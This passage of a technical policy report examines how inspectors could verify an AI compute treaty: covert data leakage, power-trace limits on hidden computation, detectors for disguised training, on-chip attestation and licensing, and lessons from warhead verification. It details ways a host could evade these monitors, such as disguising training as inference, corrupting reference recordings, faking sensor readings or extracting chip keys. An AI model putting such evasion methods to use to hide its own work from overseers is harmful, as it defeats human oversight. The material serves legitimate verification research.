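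Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would need about 46 days. These worst-case figures assume that every chip is busy serving users and the host controls every answer. Software that makes a model's output exactly reproducible could remove most of this room for hidden data, and some developers already use it.

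Other leaks are much smaller. A host could fake hardware failures and encode a message in their timing, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too little to leak a model's weights, but more than enough to report whether a secret experiment had worked.

### Has anyone built it?

The Secure Gateway Device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second. In their most demanding scenario, a 100,000-chip cluster could send out roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that specialized hardware can close the gap, since the individual parts already work at high speeds elsewhere. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, but say it would still need testing, including by specialists trying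 to break it.

In the same scenario, the host would store 1,260 petabytes of data a year on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of what such a data center costs, and more efficient record-keeping could reduce the expense considerably.

The more important limits concern what the device doesn't cover. It would not restrict incoming messages, and the design assumes that no data leaves by another route, such as a radio signal, the power line or a portable drive. It also wouldn't detect hidden work that stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the network between the chips, where training traffic would be visible, but they leave that design to later work.

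The hash checks indirectly limit hidden work. If re-runs confirm enough declared work to keep every chip busy, the host has no chip time left for anything else. But clusters often have spare capacity, and inspectors would need another way to tell whether the host was using it.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter that the host can't alter should limit how much computing the host can deny. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how tight that limit is. They call their measure β (beta), the largest hidden computation that a power trace cannot exclude, as a fraction of declared machine capacity:

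β = most hidden operations consistent with the power trace ÷ operations the machine could perform in the same period

Capacity here means the chip's peak speed in the number format the host has declared, such as 16-bit. A β of 0.5 means the host could be hiding up to half a machine's worth of work.

The difficulty is that operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The number format made the most difference, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit. The values being multiplied also changed energy use by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

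Suppose inspectors know the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each operation then used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and inspectors can't tell from the meter where in that range it fell. A host could do the work at the low end, let inspectors assume the high end, and use the difference to run about two hidden 8-bit operations, at 0.51 picojoules each, for every declared one. The chip's idle power is also uncertain by about 41 watts, which could supply a little more energy for hidden work.

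Hidden work needs chip time as well as energy, so β is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest declared cost) ÷ hidden cost + idle-power allowance

time limit = (1 − h) × speed of hidden work relative to declared work

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. As h rises, the host can hide more energy use but has less free time for undeclared work. On the A100 the two limits are equal when h is 42 percent. The energy limit is 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, and both come to 1.16. The result can exceed one because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones.

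An ordinary training run, at 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, would fall near this worst case, although in practice a cheat would struggle to use every moment that a chip spends waiting for data. If confirmed work used 90 percent of capacity, the time limit would cap hidden work at 0.2 machines, regardless of the meter reading.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that may be higher than any real schedule can reach, so Kimpson and colleagues also built a working example of cheating. They paired an honest run with one that did the same declared work with less energy and used the savings for hidden work, so that both runs used the same total energy. The cheating run hid up to 0.41 machines' worth of computation. When little is known about a host beyond its number format, the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

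The table converts these results into numbers of chips for a cluster of 100,000 A100s. The conversion is illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues give no version of β for a whole facility, where a host could spread declared and hidden work unevenly. The last column assumes the hidden work continues for 90 days.

| What the inspecting side knows or assumes | β | Equivalent chips at full speed | Hidden operations in 90 days |
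|---|---|---|---|
| Power and declared number format, upper bound | 1.16 | 116,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, demonstrated with matched energy | at least 0.41 | at least 41,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 34,000 | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Also that hidden work resembles two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 | 7,100 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Also that the chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | 5,900 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

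Even the tightest result would allow about 10²⁵ FLOP in nine weeks, so it would not help much with a strict training cap. It would be valuable for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which 5,900 chips would take about 17 years to reach.

But the tightest result depends on conditions that inspectors can't yet guarantee. Re-running the declared work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed at which the host's chips ran, and they have no deployable way to determine it. Without that information, β stays at about 1. The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the cheat is doing, which may not hold. It is more plausible to assume that secret training of a leading model would use 16-bit numbers, and that assumption alone lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66.

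The measurements also come from A100s in a laboratory, and were read from the chips' own energy counters. A separate meter on the power cable would also pick up losses from power conversion and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

### Why training has a rhythm

A power meter may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips pause after each step to combine their adjustments, so their power draw rises and falls together, roughly once a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the pause.

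Inference has no common rhythm, because the software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. The peaks and dips of thousands of conversations mostly average out.

Training is also recognizable from the power draw of a single chip. After working out how the model should change, the chip updates the weights, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Power dips briefly during this update, and inference has no equivalent. But inference does not load a chip evenly, because reading a long prompt is limited by arithmetic, as most of training is, while generating the answer is limited by memory.

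Four studies try to recognize training from these differences. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the supply to a whole site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) use a current probe clamped around the power cable of one chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from the chips' own sensors.

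| Study | Hardware and data | Adversary | Errors on ordinary work | Errors on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues (site power) | Simulated site; costs measured on one A100 | Knows the detector; eight disguises, one at a time | Misses up to 4% of five-minute traces; 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hides 73% of five-minute windows and 13% of day-long runs |
| Kimpson (supply current) | One H200; 23.4 hours; one small model | Five disguises, none adapted to the detector; also a corrupted reference | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Misses at most 0.1% of five-second windows, and none of 188 hidden episodes |
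| Gargiulo and Kulp (supply current) | One H200; 1,610 five-second recordings; 17 language models | Four disguises | Misclassifies 3% of recordings | Misses at most 1% for three disguises and 12–52% for the fourth |
| Rahman and Tajdari (chip sensors) | Nine Nvidia models; 1,404 runs | 20 families of disguise, but sensors that nobody can tamper with | Misses 1.1% of training; 3.06% false alarms | Gets 13–57% of the hardest cases wrong |

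### A meter on the whole site

The site meter is the easiest to install, because inspectors could clamp it to an incoming cable without going near the servers. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were fast enough, provided that each reading averaged power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down as they heat up or develop faults. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The researchers instead used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar that searches for the strongest slowly changing frequency. It still detected 96 percent of training traces when the rhythm drifted widely.

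Making the amount of work in each step very uneven was the only disguise that seriously weakened detection. In its strongest form, it hid 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a training run lasts for weeks and the host has to evade detection in every window. When the researchers combined a day's windows, they caught 87 percent of such runs, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 honest days.

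The disguise also made training less efficient. In a test on a small model, the host needed 93 percent more compute to get equally good results, which would stretch a 90-day run to 174 days on the same chips. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

A host with money to spend might buy batteries that discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips pause. The meter would then record a flat load, and training would lose no speed. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that sites may install such equipment for innocent reasons, because swings in training power cause problems for the electricity grid. Inspectors could respond by putting another meter on the batteries or between the batteries and the chips. If the batteries are inside the server racks, that meter has to be inside the racks too.

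The meter can also raise false alarms because it detects any regular cycle. Running a model over a huge batch of documents can produce one, as can some scientific software. If an agreement permits small training runs, those will produce a regular cycle too, and the meter can't measure how large a run is. It might also miss reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference from outside.

### A probe on every chip

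A probe on an individual chip picks up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded current ten million times a second and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other computing. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models not in its training data. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95 percent when they kept only one sample in 256.

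The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. For three of the disguises, it recognized at least 99 percent of the recordings. The fourth used a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and spread those updates thinly among ordinary inference. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during a weight update raised detection to at least 98 percent, but also added some false alarms on recordings that the researchers had not used to tune the rule.

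Kimpson's detector instead used only a record of the host's declared work, with no model of what training looks like. It learned the current one chip drew while reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. This approach suits an agreement that requires hosts to declare all their work, and inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise.

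Inspectors do need a complete, uncorrupted recording of the declared work, however. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. Corrupted recordings were more dangerous. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold hid the most difficult case completely, without causing any additional false alarms that might have revealed the problem.

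A reference recorded in a single session also worked poorly on other days, when it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise several recording sessions and repeat them whenever the host introduced a new kind of work, which a large cloud company might find intolerable.

No one has shown that one probe can monitor many chips at once, and fitting probes to every chip in a large site would take considerable work. Inspectors could fit them to a sample instead, but the host would see which chips had probes and could train secretly on the others. The host might also object to the probes themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals like those the probes measure to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, so a rival would accept a slow meter at the site entrance much more easily.

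### Sensors already in the chips

Rahman and Tajdari avoid the installation problem by using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Taking them once a second doesn't slow the work or expose any code or data. The researchers spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving their classifier in response. The classifier averaged 92.2 percent accuracy against disguises it had not seen, but five of the 20 disguise families kept detection below 90 percent.

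At the 3.06 percent false-alarm rate, a single check of 100,000 chips running legitimate workloads would flag about 3,060 of them. A large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips together, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. They would have more trouble with a legitimate workload that resembles training, because it could also trigger thousands of alarms at once.

The main weakness is that the host's software reads the sensors. It could report invented numbers, or replay readings from an hour of actual inference while the chips trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results depend on hardware that prevents this. The sensors are much more useful to a cloud company checking on its customers, because customers who rent chips don't control the system that reads the sensors. When a government owns the building, the method gives inspectors almost no assurance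 until the chips can prove that their readings are genuine.

### Where the studies agree and clash

All four studies find that training is easy to recognize when nobody disguises it. Rahman, Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp all found that it is harder to detect when small updates are scattered through a lot of inference. Kimpson reports the best detection rates but did not test that disguise, so the results don't show that the newer method solves this problem.

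Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2 percent for the sensor classifier in their baseline test, which had no disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp cite that figure as the classifier's average against disguised training, but the fair comparison is with Rahman and Tajdari's 92.2 percent.

Results appear to conflict on whether a detector works outside the laboratory that built it. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier fitted to one type of data center chip was more than 90 percent accurate on another type. But when Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same model of chip, both had serious faults. The one that had been trained on disguised workloads labeled every sample of declared prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake, but it missed all the training in the most difficult case.

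These results are compatible if unfamiliar work makes detection harder than unfamiliar hardware does. Similarly, Gargiulo and Kulp found that new disguises reduced detection more than new models did. This is a problem for inspectors, who can find out which chips a site has but can't know in advance what a cheat will run on them.

The weak limits on β are compatible with the high detection rates for training, because β concerns the amount of work and uses only total energy, while the detectors use patterns over time. A meter might show fairly reliably that a large training run is in progress but not help determine whether it used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. That would be enough to enforce a rule against unannounced training, but not a precise cap on operations.

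### Against a hostile state

High accuracy on ordinary work applies, in effect, only when the operator is not trying to hide anything. A state that wanted to cheat would study the detector first. It could buy the same chips and meters, rebuild the detector in its own laboratory and test ways of hiding the work until the detector missed it. None of the four studies tested a detector against an opponent with that much time and money. The site-power simulation did assume that the operator knew the detector, but it tested its eight disguises separately, and a state could combine them.

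Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much their disguises slowed training for four of the models and found that speed fell by 28 to 69 percent. At those speeds, a 90-day run would take about four to ten months on the same chips. A company renting the chips might give up, but a government that expected a decisive advantage would probably accept the delay or build a larger cluster.

The state would control almost everything on its side of the meter as well, including the batteries, the sensor software and the work that inspectors record as a reference. The available experiments were done under much easier conditions. The two probe studies each used one chip, the sensor study used at most eight at a time, and the site meter has been tried only on simulated data. A real site would have thousands of chips, a changing mix of customers and staff told to make the readings look normal.

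Inspectors should therefore treat a meter that raises no alarm as weak evidence until they have tested it. Kimpson recommends having the host openly train an agreed model to see whether the alarm goes off. In that study, one badly calibrated detector missed almost all of the open training, so a single trial would have exposed it. But the detector with corrupted threshold data recognized open training more than 99 percent of the time and missed all of the best-hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to include disguised training in their trials, and they could only use the disguises they knew about.

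## Controls built into chips, and how rivals could trust a shared device

Readings from the sensors inside an AI chip would be much better evidence if the host's software couldn't fake them. The chip could sign each reading with a secret key that the host can't extract. The same protected hardware could identify the chip, help locate it, count its operations, or prevent it from running without a current license. Nvidia already sells chips with some of these functions. But an American company designs these chips, and the host of a Chinese data center would have constant physical access to them, so each government would have a reason to distrust the data they produce.

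### What a chip could report or refuse to do

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is or what software it is running. According to Ansari, attestation on the H100 relies on a secret key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Anyone who wants proof sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip takes fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signs them together with that number, and sends them back to be compared with a list of approved values.

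Such a check would probably have exposed the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key to sign with. The check reveals little about what a chip is being used for, since a genuine chip with approved firmware can still train a forbidden model. To attest a workload, the protection would have to cover every chip in the job. Ansari judged in April 2026 that the existing technology is better suited to checking single chips than full training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips.

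Locating a chip takes one more step. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore allows at most 150 kilometers of distance. If a landmark server in Singapore queries a chip declared to be in southern Malaysia, a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometers. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least about 13 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald likewise describes the method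 as a way to rule out that a chip is farther away than its buyer.

The method works only while the key stays secret. A cheat who extracted the key could use a small computer in Malaysia to sign the replies while the chip ran in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, describes signal delay as the most promising way to locate chips. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The method suits export controls better than a treaty, because treaty inspectors would need to know whether a chip is in a particular hall in Guizhou, not just which country it is in. A network delay of just 0.2 milliseconds makes the location uncertain by 30 kilometers. The landmark server would also have to be nearby, in a place where the host couldn't tamper with it.

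The chip could also record how much computing it does. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against a determined opponent.

A stronger design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari reviews, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would control circuitry that the chip needs and hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. A signed license would top up the allowance. If the allowance reached zero, the block would stop that circuitry and the chip would fail. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. A license for 3.1 × 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 90 days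 at 40 percent of peak speed. In a milder version from a RAND study, a chip with an expired license would slow to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a 90-day job would take almost 25 years.

Neither version can limit the size of a single model. A state could pool the allowances of 100,000 licensed chips and use 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in one training run. The chips would have to combine their records to enforce a cap on model size.

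### What exists and what would need new silicon

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware, from currently deployable to speculative. The table covers those that depend on the chips. Its last column shows which functions software or outside equipment could add and which need new circuits.

| Function | What exists | What needs development | Could chips already sold have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
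| Attesting identity and firmware | Commercial products | Resistance to a government that has the chip in its hands; coverage of large training runs | Yes, if the chip left the factory with a protected key |
| Locating by signal delay | Demonstrations on H100s; rated near-term | Stronger tamper resistance in hardware | Yes, on the same condition |
| Counting operations | Counters for finding faults | Counters that the host can't alter | Only the weak version |
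| Expiring licenses and off-switches | Intel sells processors with features that a license unlocks | Designs that can withstand a government; no working prototype | Perhaps a weak version in firmware; the security blocks need new silicon |
| Slow links outside a fixed group of chips | Fast links inside a group | Rated speculative on the chip and near-term in outside equipment | Only through outside equipment |
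| Approval of a training run by several governments | No prototype | Key management, and what happens if a government doesn't answer | Only if they had secure licensing first |

Ansari points out that the functions most useful to a treaty are the least developed. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, coverage would become wide enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then, inspectors would have to deal with millions of chips that have weak controls or none.

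Some controls could be obsolete by then. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections, which weakens the case for restricting fast links between chips.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Most of the pressure for controls built into chips comes from American export policy, which aims to keep advanced chips out of China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to guard exports against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports a 42 to 0 vote. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December, the last committee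 chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would be less intrusive than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits would all qualify. Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for a periodic audit, which is a fair objection because the text doesn't require surprise visits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause specifying that the act does not require a kill switch or a geofence (a control that disables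 a chip outside a permitted area).

The industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He concedes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Two unnamed sources say Google tracks its own AI chips to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*), so the trade association's doubts look overstated.

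In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional program that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small program on their servers, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can only read data, and Nvidia publishes its source code. The service can check attestations from the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

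Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that a voluntary program was unlikely to do much to control smuggling, because a smuggler would not install the software. Nvidia then began to make the program less voluntary. In November 2026, the company reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted official partner status, although it still did not automatically receive every customer's location data (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds".

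TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing it. For scale, 100,000 chips is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how it will verify location during audits.

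Even if every customer installed the program, China would have little reason to rely on it. The readings go to an American company, which also decides whether an attestation is valid and helps US officials enforce export controls against China. A treaty would need hardware that both sides control.

### A sealed module with its own processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design for such hardware, known as flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the report. The design would put a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and the chip's memory, and could hold several AI chips.

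Suppose a state wants to show that it trained a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Each guarantee processor would record the work its chip did on the model, then encrypt and sign the record. Processors in different enclosures would verify each other's signatures and add up the totals. The final statement would confirm that the total was below 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing the exact number or anything else about the training. The same modules could also report location, run an agreed test on a model, or encrypt its weights so that only approved modules could use them.

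If someone tried to open an enclosure, sensors would wipe its secret keys, and the module could no longer sign anything. The parties could also choose to have a circuit blow microscopic fuses and ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. Without a reliable clock, a host could make an expired license look current.

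Governments could use the modules only for verification, so that a state could still break the rules but would have trouble hiding it. Or they could load rules for the modules to enforce, such as a ban on any training run above a threshold unless several governments approve it. Changing these rules would require signatures from certain states or a large majority of the parties.

The modules might also have to install a signed update every three months or so, or block their chips. This would let the parties repair security flaws, but it would also let the signers stop the chips by withholding their signatures. If every government had to sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's modules. Requiring only a majority could give a hostile bloc power over another state's data centers. A verification-only agreement with no compulsory updates would avoid this risk, but would leave known flaws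 in place on any machine whose owner chose not to fix them.

Petrie and colleagues also modeled whether states would stick to an agreement, and found that they would if a defector had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory was no more than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. In a simplified calculation where the agreement is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, defecting at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as the agreement. A government with the same chance of winning that put the risk at 1 percent and thought victory twice as good as the agreement would value defecting at 1.49, and so would defect. The device affects only the chance of winning, which it lowers by shortening a cheat's head start.

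Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect high physical security and sophisticated protocols to take several years. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip, since all of the chip's traffic has to pass through it. The device also can't detect a computation's purpose. A program that searches for security holes looks the same whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. A state with its own chip factories could also go back to making ordinary chips.

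For chips already in use, Petrie and colleagues suggest a cruder arrangement in which a custom network card would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and locks, seals, sensors and cameras would replace the enclosure. This could be ready much sooner, but it would depend on people to guard the equipment and inspect the seals.

### What each side fears

The inspecting side fears that the host could replace the device's firmware, copy its key, or feed it false inputs. Any of these could produce signed, reassuring statements about work that never happened. Arms control specialists use "authentication" to mean the checks that convince an inspecting side that equipment is genuine and reports accurately.

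The host fears that the device does more than its makers admit. It might copy model weights, record how engineers train a model, reveal the site's location for military targeting, or switch the machines off in a crisis. The host's process for approving the device is called certification. The same device has to pass both certification and the inspector's checks, though the evidence that reassures one government may alarm the other. For example, an inspector would like to open the device whenever something seems odd, but the host would worry about what the inspector might put inside.

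China has already raised the host's fears in public. At the end of July 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of the regulator's statement. According to the regulator, US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The statement as quoted does not name the experts or describe any test.

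Nvidia replied within days, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should, because hackers would find and exploit any built-in control. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the idea of government access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia distinguishes such hardware from software that customers choose to install, like a feature for finding a lost phone.

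Its argument is strong against a secret control held by one government, but weaker against a published design that several governments have examined. The published design would still carry the risk of a single point of failure, because a stolen update key could affect every module at once. The distinction between voluntary software and built-in controls is also harder to maintain now that Nvidia has made its tracking software compulsory for some foreign customers. That software can't disable a chip, but Foster plans to introduce a bill next year requiring advanced chips to verify a license before going online, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

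Even a sincere denial can't settle the matter either, because neither Nvidia nor Beijing has a practical way to prove that 80 billion transistors contain no hidden function. So a suspicious government must be able to check any treaty device for itself.

### How rivals could check the same device

Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from both sides review each design decision together and investigate anything that nobody can justify. They also propose publishing the full design and software of the guarantee processor, building on open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and having the parties monitor its factories. This approach is far more realistic for a small separate processor than for the AI chip itself, because Nvidia is unlikely to publish the chip's design and few people could review it in full.

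Inspectors would also take finished modules apart, because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The factory would make more modules than the site needs, and each side would pick some at random to destroy and compare with the design. At a site with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and one module per server, a host would have to doctor 125 modules, or one in ten, to hide 1,000 chips. If inspectors opened 30 random modules, they would have about a 96 percent chance of finding a doctored one. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at $500,000. At that price, the 240 chips in the opened modules would cost about $7.5 million, unless the design let inspectors remove the guarantee processor without destroying the chips.

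Random sampling protects the host much less. A spy might need only one bugged module in the right server, and opening 30 of 1,250 modules would give the host only a 2.4 percent chance of finding it.

The host therefore needs to control what a bugged module could send. The module's only line to the inspectors could be one-way and slow, and carry messages in a fixed format that the host can copy and read. A module that had copied a terabyte of weights would then be unable to send them out. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device takes the same approach. The rest of the module would need shielding to block radio transmissions, and the host would control its power supply.

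However, the one-way line can't carry licenses or updates into the module. A module that accepts outside commands needs an inbound channel, which gives a rival more to attack. Verification alone is much easier for a host to accept than remote enforcement.

After installation, a module would need a tamper-evident housing, which shows that someone has opened it even if it can't keep them out. Ansari recommends this standard over a tamper-proof one because a government with a good laboratory and enough time can probably defeat any enclosure. The parties could share custody by keeping spare modules in a room with two locks, one for each side, and by both attending repairs. Inspectors would check the seals on each visit. They would also sometimes swap an installed module for a spare and take the old one apart to check whether the host had altered it after delivery.

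Some sabotage could get past all of these safeguards. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A factory could change the chemical impurities in a few transistors so that they behave differently while the layout still matches the drawings. It could also swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package, or build in a block of circuitry from a corrupt supplier. No software update can repair such hardware. Sampling, open designs and one-way outputs each cover some of what the others miss, but inspectors can estimate how many modules have been doctored only if they know how to recognize the tampering.

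### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Weapons inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. To confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, an inspector would measure the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only the result, such as a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on prototypes between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later developed one together. Both fears arise here too, since the host might rig the light to turn green for anything, and the inspector's equipment might secretly save the measurement.

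A simple device is easier for both sides to trust. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a warhead measurement device around a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. They reasoned that nobody making the chip then could have planned to sabotage an arms inspection decades later, and that specialists could examine such a simple circuit. A guarantee processor can't be nearly that simple, because it has to keep up with the traffic of an AI chip. But the part that forms the final statement and sends it to inspectors could be small, slow and separate from the rest.

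In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret, rather than measuring it and hiding it behind a barrier. The method compares a warhead awaiting inspection with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile.

The inspector would send a beam of neutrons through each object toward an array of detectors on the far side. Normally, the pattern of counts would form a revealing image. Before the test, however, the host would privately load each detector with a number of counts that complements the expected reading:

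preloaded count + expected count from a real warhead = N

Here N is the same agreed number for every detector. If N is 5,000 and a real warhead would add 2,000 counts at some point in the image, the host would preload that detector with about 3,000. After the test, every detector should read about 5,000 for a real warhead, and the inspector would see a featureless image. The random variation also reveals nothing about the warhead, because any count of 5,000 varies by about 71 in either direction. If a fake let through 10 percent more neutrons at that point, the detector would read about 5,200, which is above 5,000 by almost three times the normal variation.

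A host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host would prepare two sets of detectors without knowing which set the inspector would use on the reference warhead and which on the other. If the sets differ, the host has a 50 percent chance of being caught, rising to 97 percent over five independent trials. The detectors could be tubes in which neutrons form visible bubbles, so they would contain no electronics for either side to tamper with.

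Inspectors of AI data centers can copy the information barrier more easily than the neutron test. They can seal a full log inside a device that releases only an agreed answer, as the flexHEG module would. The neutron test depends on a reference object, and there is no standard training run that every lawful run would match. The two sides must also agree on the questions beforehand. If inspectors could keep asking whether a run was below some limit, with a different limit each time, 20 yes-or-no answers would narrow the true figure to about a millionth of the original range.

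### Testing equipment together before a treaty

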